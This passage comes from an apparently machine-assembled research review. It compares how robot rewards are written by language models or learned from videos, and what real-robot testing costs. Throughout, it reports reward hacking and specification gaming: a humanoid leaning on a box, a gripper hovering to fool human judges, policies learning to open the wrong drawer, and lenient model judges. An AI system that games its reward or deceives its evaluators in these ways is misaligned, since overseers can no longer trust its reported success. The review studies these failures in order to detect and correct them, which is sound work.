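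The first reward function shows why leaning paid off. Good hand contact was worth at most 0.15 points per step, the same as moving the box closer to the target. Delivering the box earned a bonus of 8, whether or not the robot had used its hands. After examining the images, GPT-5 reported that the contact was weak and uneven, and changed the reward for moving the box forward to:

forward reward = forward motion × the smaller of (left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

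Each hand's contact score lies between 0 and 1. If the left hand scores 0.6 and the right hand 0, the original reward for hand contact uses the average, 0.3, so the robot earns part of the reward with only one hand. The new formula uses the smaller score, 0, so the robot earns nothing for moving the box forward until both hands are in place. GPT-5 made the reward for getting the box closer to the target depend on both hands in the same way.

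By the end of the search, the alignment rate had risen to 0.68, while the success rate stayed at 1.00. The robot's body had not changed, so the improvement came from a better specification. The benchmark's own score could not have reflected this improvement, because the built-in check had already given the leaning robot a perfect score.

### How much the alignment scores can bear

Lee and colleagues conclude that looking at the robot's behaviour becomes essential as tasks get longer and more complex. Their experiment can't establish this, because the humanoid tasks were not only longer than the tabletop tasks but also used a different robot body and different kinds of instructions. For the tabletop tasks, the researchers used the benchmark's own descriptions, which can be very short. The one for the charger covers picking it up and inserting it into the receptacle, with almost no detail about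 how. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so the researchers wrote them, and the one for the package describes in full how to push it.

The richer instructions may explain much of the gap. If an instruction asks only for an end state, a robot that reaches it has mostly done what it was told. To test this, researchers could give the tabletop arm an instruction as detailed as the humanoid's, or tell the humanoid only to get the box to the target. The new instructions also make the comparison with the experts' rewards a little unfair, because the experts wrote them before the instructions existed.

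Three training runs per task is also very few. If one run fails completely instead of succeeding completely, average success over four tasks falls by about 0.08. Eureka's lead in success on the humanoid tasks was 0.10, so a different result in little more than one run could account for it. RDA's lead in alignment, 0.23, is more than twice as large. There were probably so few runs because a full search for one humanoid task took 240 to 360 hours of computing time on expensive GPUs.

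A more serious doubt is whether GPT-4.1, the judge, rated alignment accurately. On the basketball task, RDA had a perfect alignment rate but no successes. GPT-4.1 was told to give the top rating only to videos in which the robot achieved every goal, so a robot that never scored should not have received it. The built-in check may have missed some good shots. But Lee and colleagues also report that the rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it, so GPT-4.1 probably rated the videos too highly. Without the basketball task, RDA's lead in alignment shrinks from 0.23 to about 0.14, and the two methods succeed almost equally often.

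Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, provide a more direct test of such judges, though with walking robots instead of manipulation. They asked for particular gaits, such as a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together. Three vision-language models rated videos of the results from 1 to 5, and a separate program measured the movement from the simulator's data:

| Method | Average rating for the trot | Measured accuracy |
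|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The measured accuracy is the product of four scores, for staying upright, keeping to the right speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly. A very low score on any of them brings the product close to zero, so some of these robots may have had the right leg pattern at the wrong speed. Even so, the ratings were nearly the same for the best robot and one with an accuracy below 10%. Sadikoglu and colleagues accept that ratings from these models can't establish on their own that the legs are moving correctly. They also asked people to compare pairs of videos. For two gaits of a four-legged robot, people preferred ROOT's version to those of its rivals taken together, although some rivals had scored higher on measured leg contact, so the coded measure didn't fully capture what people wanted either.

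A thrown box is much easier to see than a badly timed footstep, so the package result is more credible than small differences in average alignment. Some evidence for RDA also doesn't depend on the judge. Lee and colleagues added RDA's components to Eureka one at a time and tested each version on the package and charger tasks. Adding the analysis of images raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The built-in checks determine success, so a lenient judge can't have caused the increase in success.

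The evidence for dividing instructions into subtasks is weaker. The paper reports that this step raised the success rate further, from 0.83 to 1.00, but the appendix gives RDA's success rates on the two tasks as 1.00 and 0.67, an average of about 0.83.

RDA selected its reward functions using GPT-5's scores for how well the robot did each subtask. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues used a different model, GPT-4.1, for the final evaluation, but both models come from OpenAI and may miss the same faults. If they do, the search will keep a flawed reward function and the final score won't reflect the flaw.

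### Requests in people's own words

In the experiments for *ROSETTA* (2026), people wrote the instructions and judged the results. The researchers hired annotators through Upwork, a freelancing website. Each annotator watched a video of a simulated arm and typed what it should do differently, in any words they liked. One wrote "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." Another wondered whether the arm could just rotate the ball.

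The system then went through these steps:

1. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, rewrote the request so that it made sense on its own, using images from the last attempt and the earlier requests. In "no, get it to the center", for example, it had to identify what "it" was and which centre the person meant.
2. GPT-4o planned a series of stages for the arm to complete.
3. Another model, o1-mini, turned the plan into code for a reward function and a success check.
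4. The researchers trained policies on up to three versions of the reward for each generation.
5. The annotator watched the results, chose a favourite and could then make another request.

The annotators made 116 requests in 35 chains of two to four. Eighty requests were for short tasks with a ball, and 36 were for longer tasks such as stacking cubes or putting objects in a drawer. The annotators could word their requests freely, but there were some limits on what they could ask for.

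*ROSETTA* reports three kinds of result:

- **Semantic match (78%):** robotics experts read the generated plans and code and rated how well they matched the request.
- **Optimisability (87%):** the average success rate of the trained arm, according to the success check in the generated code.
- **Satisfaction (86%):** the share of requests after which the annotator was more satisfied than before.

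The paper's summary calls the second figure the success rate. But the system writes the success check as part of its own code, and may check for the wrong thing. According to the *ROSETTA* project page, the figure measures only whether training can achieve the coded goal, not whether that goal is what the person asked for.

One control experiment shows how misleading the success rate can be. The researchers removed the first step, so the later steps received the annotators' words unedited. When a request was unclear, this version often returned the old reward function almost unchanged. The arm had already learned to do well on that reward, so the success rate stayed high even though satisfaction fell.

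The overall figures of 87% and 86% are close, but there were many differences between individual cases. Only 66% of the policies that annotators chose had the highest success rate among the options. In one case, the annotator wanted the arm to push a ball along the table to a spot beside a bin without picking it up. The policies with high success rates picked it up anyway, because the bonus for getting the ball to the right place outweighed the penalty for opening the gripper. The annotator preferred a policy with a success rate of 0, which pushed the ball gently but never got it to the target. This annotator cared more about how the ball moved than where it ended up, but had not made that clear in the request.

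The success rate fell from 95% at the first request in a chain to 78% by the fourth, while the share of annotators who were more satisfied was roughly 90% at both points.

The satisfaction figure is limited because annotators could be more satisfied than before without being fully satisfied, and they had already picked the version they liked best. Each chain also had only one annotator, which suits a test of personal preferences but doesn't show whether other people would agree.

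*ROSETTA* did better than Eureka and Text2Reward overall, but about 80% of the requests changed the task, and each system had only one round to respond. Eureka and Text2Reward are meant to refine a reward for a fixed task over several rounds. They did as well as *ROSETTA* or better on requests that only corrected how the robot performed the same task. The comparison is good evidence that *ROSETTA* handles changing goals better, but not that it writes better rewards for a fixed goal.

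### What the built-in check hides

These experiments differ in how much the instruction asked for, and in how independent the final judge was of the search for a reward:

| Experiment | Who wrote the instruction | What guided the choice of reward | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, main tests | Mostly the benchmark's designers | The task's own score | The same score |
| RDA, tabletop tasks | The benchmark's designers | GPT-5's marks | Built-in check and GPT-4.1 |
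| RDA, humanoid tasks | The researchers | GPT-5's marks | Built-in check and GPT-4.1 |
| *ROSETTA* | Annotators | The generated check, then the annotator's choice | The same annotator, robotics experts and the generated check |

When the instruction asks for little more than an end state, language models now write rewards that work about as well as experts' rewards, and often better. This is useful for training robots, but it is weak evidence that a method can convey a goal that is hard to write down.

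Simulated manipulation tasks reveal more about reward methods when the instructions are richer. The package task exposed two ways of moving a box that nobody had asked for, and *ROSETTA*'s annotators noticed when the system had ignored them. Checking only where objects end up can't detect such failures. It can also count a correct behavior as a failure, as it did with the gentle push. Running the same check on more tasks or with more training runs would make the success rate more precise but wouldn't correct either mistake.

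None of the manipulation experiments combined a rich instruction with a fully independent human judge. RDA's judge was a model similar to the one that guided its search, and *ROSETTA*'s annotators had helped choose the policies they rated. Ma and colleagues showed 20 outsiders two videos in random order, but the videos were of a humanoid running, not of manipulation. Outsiders could also rate RDA's videos with little effort. Lee and colleagues collected 15 videos for each method on each task, or 240 for the four methods on the four humanoid tasks, which one person could rate in four hours at a minute per video.

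## Do learned rewards hold up when a robot is trained against them?

Rating finished videos is easier for a reward model than supplying the reward during training. When the model rates a fixed set of recordings, each mistake affects one rating, but a policy trained on those ratings can learn to repeat any behaviour the model overrates.

Suppose a reward model rates 1,000 recorded attempts at opening a drawer and gets 990 right. In the other ten, the gripper only covers the handle, but the model rates these attempts as perfect. The model is 99% accurate on the recordings, yet a robot trained against it may end up covering the handle in most attempts, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common and covering the handle is easier than pulling it. Training can also lead the robot into situations that appear in none of the recordings, where nobody has checked the model's scores.

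Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what people wanted the reward to capture. Rocamonde and colleagues reported little of it in their CLIP-trained humanoid, but a learned reward's score on recordings can't rule out hacking when a robot is trained against it.

### The gripper that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about that year's preference experiments, describes an early case. People compared clips of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to hover its gripper in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

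The judges were fooled, so the reward model may have reproduced their choices faithfully and still rewarded the wrong behaviour. More comparisons from the same camera could have made the problem worse. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) distinguish this error from one in which the feedback is right but the reward model generalises badly from it. They also warn that a better learning algorithm may exploit a slight error that a weaker one would miss, which fits Pan and colleagues' later results with more capable agents.

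### Accurate on recordings, poor for training

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how learned rewards generalise badly in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to generate 52,326 comparisons between recorded attempts. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons, tested it on new ones, and then used it to train a policy.

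| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On the reaching task, the bad policy earned a total learned reward of 45.0 and the good policy only 3.4, so the learning algorithm had optimized the reward correctly and did not cause the failure.

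The feeding task shows how such an accurate reward can still fail. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is measured in centimetres, with 0 at the mouth, positive numbers in front of it and negative numbers behind it. The correct rule is "closer to 0 is better", but "lower is better" gives the same ranking for positions in front of the mouth. The reward model learned something like "lower is better", and training then moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

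On the reaching task, fast joint movement coincided with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the arm learned to fold up and spin. Tien and colleagues call such errors causal confusion, because the reward model relies on something that accompanies success without causing it. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching but didn't fix scratching, and neither did more comparisons or a larger model. Scratching improved sharply only when the researchers supplied a ready-made signal for "scratched", which already contained most of the specification.

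Measuring the distance between rewards could also mislead. On the original recordings, rewards learned from a simulated teacher that made errors were closer to the true reward in EPIC distance than rewards learned from an error-free teacher, but they were further away on the behaviour that training produced. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for straying from the recordings, but the version they used made performance worse.

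They collected all their comparisons before training the policy. In the 2017 protocol, the teacher keeps comparing new clips as the behaviour changes, so the teacher would soon start to prefer other clips to those of a spinning arm.

### Training a second policy

Fresh comparisons can correct a policy without producing a reward function that works for another one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, checked for this with a retraining test:

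1. Learn a reward and a policy together, with comparisons from a simulated teacher.
2. Freeze the reward.
3. Train a new policy on it from scratch.
4. Score both policies with the true reward.

The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with ten reward-learning runs per setting and five new policies trained on each learned reward. With the number of comparisons held constant, giving the first policy more training between rounds of comparisons improved its running, but the new policies did worse. This is probably because a well-trained policy produces mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about how a beginner should improve.

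In a simpler world with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data about the outer room and sometimes gave it a higher reward than anywhere in the inner room. Some new policies did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse. Averaging five reward models reduced the mistaken high values, so every new policy did at least as well as the first.

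McKinney and colleagues note that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that extra practice had no clear effect on retraining in the small grid worlds. Still, the test covers something the usual protocol misses, because that protocol scores only the policy trained alongside the reward. If no new policy can learn from a frozen reward, the method has taught one robot a behaviour without capturing the goal in a reusable form.

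### Making failures out of successes

Newer reward models can score videos of almost any task a person can describe. They need training examples of failure, but public robot recordings show mostly successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) therefore made failure examples out of successful recordings. Their main source was Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot.

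The researchers gave each original demonstration the top score of 5. To create examples with lower scores, they kept the video but changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. A vision-language model described each video, a language model proposed new instructions, and an automatic check discarded examples whose scores didn't fit. They also kept some instructions but cut the videos short, so that they ended before the robot had finished.

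They also added RoboArena, a set of human-scored real-robot attempts, including natural failures. The training set has 45,072 examples. A separate test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 episodes with instructions that don't appear in training, and a person confirmed every score.

Lee and colleagues compared 22 vision-language models, including two of their own, by mean absolute error:

error = average of |predicted score − correct score|

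If a model predicts 4, 2 and 5 when the correct scores are 5, 2 and 3, its error is (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1. The table shows some of the models, all available by the start of 2026.

| Model | Rank | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
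| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The averages hide large differences. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one group of recordings and 1.366 on another.

Training without the manufactured failures raised the smaller RoboReward model's overall error from 0.845 to 1.450. Lee and colleagues conclude that such failures are necessary for a general reward model. But much of the benchmark consists of failures made in the same way, which favours a model trained on them. On RoboArena, where the failures are natural, leaving the manufactured ones out of training made almost no difference (0.797 against 0.806). RoboArena uses only one type of robot, so manufactured failures may still help elsewhere.

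### Does accuracy predict training success?

Lee and colleagues tested this on three simulated manipulation tasks from the Robomimic suite. They trained a vision-language model on scores from the simulator and saved copies at different stages. They then trained policies on rewards from each copy and from the original model until learning levelled off. The correlation between a copy's accuracy on recordings and the policy's true success rate was 0.83.

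This is good evidence that a very inaccurate reward trains robots badly and that improving it helps. It is weaker evidence that accuracy can rank two finished reward models with different faults, because the copies all came from one model and the researchers tested them on the same tasks used to train them.

The researchers also trained policies on a physical arm, using rewards from either a person, RoboReward 8B, or the Google robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

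| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward was clearly useful on both tasks, though it had not been trained on either. The model that was more accurate on the benchmark also produced better policies, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality.

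In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a competing reward model on over a million recordings, including many failures. Failed attempts are hard to score, so the model also learns from comparisons, where it only has to rank a success above a failure. On new recordings, the results table shows a rank correlation of 0.64 between the model's ordering and the correct order of failed, partial and successful attempts, compared with 0.50 for the better RoboReward model.

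When used to train a physical arm, Robometer raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward 4B reached 55%. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave top scores when the arm picked up the wrong object. The training system also used the scores to decide when an attempt was finished, so it ended those attempts and reinforced the mistake.

### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found the same kind of mistake in Robometer. They gave a simulated arm the instruction "open the middle drawer" and left the drawer above it partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 millimetres open. If it didn't, and the arm had opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further, they counted a wrong-object failure. The simulator measured both drawers, while the reward models received only eight images and the instruction.

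All runs began with the same policy, which had learned from demonstrations and never trained on a learned reward. The researchers trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts per run, and tested each copy on the same 512 random seeds. As a control, they trained some copies on the true reward, which measured how far the middle drawer was open. They then tested some of the finished policies on a physical arm without further training, in 120 trials per condition.

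| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True reward | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

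Training with Robometer as the reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training with the true reward raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs and in three more on a second machine. Over eight runs per reward, they were 8.3 ± 3.3 points higher with Robometer than with the true reward. The task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, so the reward caused the difference.

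The effect was smaller but still present with another drawer layout and starting policy, where the gap was 5.3 points. Any limit from 5 to 40 millimetres gave the same pattern as the 20-millimetre limit. On the physical arm, the gap between Robometer and the true reward was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

### Why the usual checks missed it

Someone using Robometer would probably check that it scores successes above failures, and that success rises during training. It passed both checks. In the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 54%, little better than a coin toss. Only 17% of the failures were of this kind, so they hardly affected the total:

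0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The 0.91 is the figure for all other failures, in which the arm mostly achieved little and which are easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect of training with a standard formula. If training maximises reward but also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, the best policy satisfies

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

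A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Under mild training, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. Both should therefore become more common, and the remaining failures, which averaged about 0.18, should become less common.

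If every attempt gets the average reward for its type and β is 0.5, the formula raises successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, and lowers other failures from 69% to 47%. Wrong-object failures can become more common whenever Robometer scores the wrong drawer well above a typical failed attempt, even if it scores the right drawer higher.

The researchers used this reasoning to predict the results of a second simulated task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions. The researchers predicted that training would go wrong in one of three arrangements, where a nearly red decoy stood in the favoured position. Training raised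 wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced them from 18% to zero in the other two.

The same idea lets researchers check a reward before training by running the starting policy, labeling its attempts, and comparing the reward for wrong-object failures with the reward for the outcomes they compete with. Luo and colleagues tried this in nine studies and predicted the result correctly in all of them, though they made two of the predictions after training.

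They also found a correction, which was to copy the simulator's state after each attempt, return every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original place, and have Robometer score the new images. The arm then got no credit for opening the upper drawer. Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, giving no reward if any other object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

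### Do the two findings conflict?

Lee and colleagues found that better reward models lead to more success, and Luo and colleagues also saw success rise with both learned rewards. The results are compatible because Lee and colleagues measured the success rate. A policy that goes from 5% to 50% success has improved, but the success rate doesn't show whether the remaining attempts are harmless misses or confident mistakes, which would matter a lot for a robot that fetches medicine.

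The studies disagree about what to conclude from accuracy on recordings. Lee and colleagues call it an effective signal of how well a reward model will perform in training. Luo and colleagues show that a good overall figure can hide a fault that training makes worse, and in one of their experiments success also fell. In that experiment, training could only choose which of 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into an otherwise unchanged policy. In two runs with one algorithm, the average Robometer score more than doubled, but successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64, although the second drop could be chance. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

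Accuracy on recordings is therefore a reasonable way to rule out bad reward models, but it isn't enough to trust one that scores well. Luo and colleagues tested only two tasks and one kind of mistake, so it remains unclear how common such faults are. A task can also reveal a mistake only if it makes that mistake possible. Meta-World's Drawer Open has only one drawer, so it can't show whether a reward model would reward opening the wrong one.

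### Would more real failures help?

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models are too generous because they learned from too few real failures, which are costly to collect and often thrown away by researchers. They tested three reward models on RoboArena recordings and measured how often each ranked two attempts in the same order as a human evaluator. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The models agreed with people 72–77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% on using tools. In a separate example, a two-armed robot knocked a lid into a bowl after being told not to, and all three models gave the attempt high rewards.

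They then gave one model, based on GPT-5, examples of bad behaviour in its prompt. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. They measured this accuracy on recordings and didn't train a robot on the improved rewards.

One objection is that video lacks information about force and touch, but Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these attempts well without it. Another is that reward models should estimate their own uncertainty instead, but those estimates are hard to calibrate for failures if the model was trained only on successes.

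Robometer gives their position mixed support. Adding failed attempts to its training raised its rank correlation on new recordings from 0.54 to 0.64. But even after training on many failures and on videos paired with the wrong instruction, it still rewarded opening the wrong drawer. The kind of failure probably matters as well as the number. Luo and colleagues recommend examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

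A more cautious approach is to use the learned reward only to decide when a robot needs help. In *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), a person takes over when Robometer's progress estimate drops or stalls, and the policy learns from the person's corrections. This avoids training the policy to maximise Robometer's scores, but the estimate might never drop or stall if the arm smoothly opens the wrong drawer.

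### What simulation makes possible

Most of this evidence depends on repeating training many times with a known true reward. McKinney and colleagues retrained 50 times for each HalfCheetah setting. Luo and colleagues evaluated 41 policies in 20,992 attempts for just one drawer layout. With a single run per reward, they couldn't have told whether a rise in wrong-object failures came from the reward or from chance. An earlier test on the physical arm, with one trained policy per reward and 40 trials each, was too small to settle that question.

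Other researchers can also rerun the reaching experiment, since Tien and colleagues have released the code and data for it.

Researchers still have to choose which mistakes to count in simulation, however. Luo and colleagues could detect wrong-object failures because they had defined them in terms of drawer positions. Their success check alone would have recorded the same failure whether the robot opened the wrong drawer or did nothing.

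## What does testing on real robots cost, and can simulation stand in for it?

Luo and colleagues ran 20,992 simulated attempts to evaluate their policies on one drawer layout. At three minutes per attempt, a single physical arm would need about 1,050 hours, or 131 eight-hour days. Researchers test reward methods in simulation to avoid spending this much time, but the time saved doesn't show that the results would hold on a real robot.

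### What goes into the cost

Published evaluations rarely give a total cost, though some report the number of rollouts or hours of work. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluating the robot policy OpenVLA took more than 2,500 rollouts and 100 hours of human labour at three institutions. That is about 2.4 minutes per rollout to reset the scene, run the robot and record the result. These figures exclude the tests researchers run while still developing a policy.

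Hardware can be a fairly small part of the cost of testing on real robots. Zhou and colleagues used an arm that costs less than $3,500. But after about eight hours of continuous testing, its motors overheated and the measured success rate fell, although the policy hadn't changed. The researchers now rest the arm for 20 minutes every six hours. When the arm hits something hard enough to make its motors fail, they also have to run that attempt again.

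Careful testing takes more labour. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The tasks ranged from turning a mug upright to coring and slicing an apple. The team ran 1,800 physical rollouts, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. Before each rollout, an operator arranged the objects to match a picture laid over the live camera view, which made the tests fairer but slower.

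The operators didn't know which policy they were testing. They scored each rollout by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with 2.3% of the success judgements and 6.3% of all the answers, so people make some errors even when scoring fairly clear events.

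After the evaluation, the team found that it had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. It did not repeat the physical tests because of the cost, but checked the effect of the error with a smaller experiment in simulation.

Someone also has to stop the robot from damaging itself or its surroundings. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of seven universities that test one another's policies on the same type of arm. Before a new policy goes out to the other laboratories, a specially trained person runs it in a few scenes, ready to intervene. Testing a reward method probably requires more supervision, because training a policy on the robot means running many versions that don't work yet.

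### Telling 60% from 70%

Suppose a policy trained on one reward has a true success rate of 60%, and a policy trained on another has a true rate of 70%. Researchers usually want at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of rollouts needed per policy is then roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

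Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates, and 7.85 comes from the two chosen error limits. For 60% and 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353. A slightly different version gives 356, which matches the figure in the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

The table uses that second version, with an assumed one minute for each attempt and another two to reset the scene and score the result.

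| True success rates | Rollouts per policy | Rollouts for both | Hours on one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 | 64 | 3 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 | 164 | 8 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 712 | 36 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 | 2,942 | 147 |

Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes 36 hours. The robot spends 12 of those hours attempting the task, and people spend the other 24 resetting the scene. Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the time needed.

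Few researchers test this much. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers and found that most commonly they ran 10 to 20 rollouts per condition, and that none reported confidence intervals. With 20 rollouts each, a policy with a true success rate of 60% will beat one with a true rate of 70% in roughly 20% of comparisons and tie with it in another 10%. The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

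Even the recommended trial counts can be too low. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that with ten trials, a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. It advises at least 100 trials per task to resolve differences smaller than 10 points. A hundred trials narrow the margin on a single rate to about 10 points, but they would detect a difference between 60% and 70% only about a third of the time.

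Researchers can reduce the number of real-robot trials they need by starting both policies from the same positions, so that an unusually easy scene helps both. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference, though the number depends on how often the policies disagree. Researchers can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes a test of this kind that uses up to 32% fewer trials. Stopping early helps least when the difference between policies is small. According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine* (2025), tests with few trials generally have little power to detect gaps of less than 20 points.

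Arkhangelskiy gets more information from each rollout by recording how long the robot takes to succeed. Comparing these times distinguished two policies with 25 rollouts per object, while comparing success rates at a fixed time limit did not. This method is good for comparing policies that move objects between bins, but it is less suitable for judging a reward, because an arm that yanks a drawer open would score better than one that eases it open.

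### Every reward needs its own policies

The 36 hours are for comparing two finished policies. Comparing two rewards also requires training a policy on each. A single run may not be enough, because the same reward can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in the next, as McKinney and colleagues showed in their retraining experiments. The Toyota team's statistics cover the variation between rollouts but not between training runs, which the team says would be very expensive to measure.

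A modest study might compare four rewards, with three training runs for each and 100 rollouts per trained policy. That is 1,200 rollouts, or 60 hours at three minutes each. Running the study on six tasks would take 360 hours.

Training takes additional robot time. Luo and colleagues used 5,040 attempts per run, which would take a physical arm 252 hours at the same pace. Starting with a capable policy can make physical training much shorter, as in RoboReward's experiments on a real arm. But methods that search for a reward need many more runs. One Eureka search trains 80 policies, and giving each just ten physical rollouts would take 40 hours, before any thorough test of the best one.

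### Sharing the work, or automating it

RoboArena spreads real-robot testing over many laboratories. An evaluator arranges a scene, makes up a task and receives two policies without being told which they are. After running both from nearly the same starting position, the evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better one and explains the choice. Evaluators get a credit for each comparison, which they can use to have a policy of their own tested by other people.

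Atreya and colleagues collected 612 of these comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also had evaluators run the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts, or about 214 hours if each took three minutes. Around 100 comparisons were enough to rank the seven policies well. The ranking was more accurate than one from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks, probably because the evaluators had chosen more varied tasks.

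Evaluators often gave two attempts the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because the robot moved more quickly or confidently. A built-in success check would miss such preferences. However, the network helps only with the final evaluation, since its members don't train a new policy for every reward someone wants to try.

AutoEval keeps the physical robot but replaces most of the human work:

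1. The policy attempts the task, such as opening a drawer.
2. A vision-language model looks at the result and answers a question like "Is the drawer open?"
3. A separate learned policy puts the scene back as it was.
4. Another model checks the reset. If repeated resets fail, the system sends a person a message.

Setting up the system for a new task takes one to three hours of human effort, which includes collecting about 1,000 example images and 100 demonstrations of resetting the scene. In one 24-hour test, the system ran about 850 attempts on drawer tasks and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the test took three minutes of human time instead of about 16 hours. They also give a more general figure of 500 attempts a day. At that rate, the 712 attempts needed to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one would take about a day and a half.

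AutoEval's scores agreed closely with those from human-run tests, with an average correlation of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. But if vision-language models both supply the reward and judge success, the reward and the judgment may share mistakes, as RDA's reward designer and judge might. In 50 attempts to put a toy eggplant in a sink, AutoEval wrongly marked three as successes. It also gives only a pass or a fail, so anyone interested in how the robot did the task has to watch the videos.

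### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Simulation is much cheaper still, and its scores can be useful if they rank policies correctly. The best-known attempt to show this is SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes built to look like particular real ones. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced SIMPLER, reports a strong correlation between simulated and physical test results. SIMPLER ranked all the policies correctly on all but one task.

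Later tests with other policies were less encouraging. Zhou and colleagues found that SIMPLER sometimes matched real performance well, including on opening a drawer. But one policy that had a high success rate at putting an eggplant in a real sink did very badly with the simulated one. Differences between simulated and real images may affect some policies more than others, which would change how the policies rank. The simulator also couldn't model cloth, so the researchers left out their folding task.

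*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators against the same physical set-up. The researchers tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks while changing the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the object handled.

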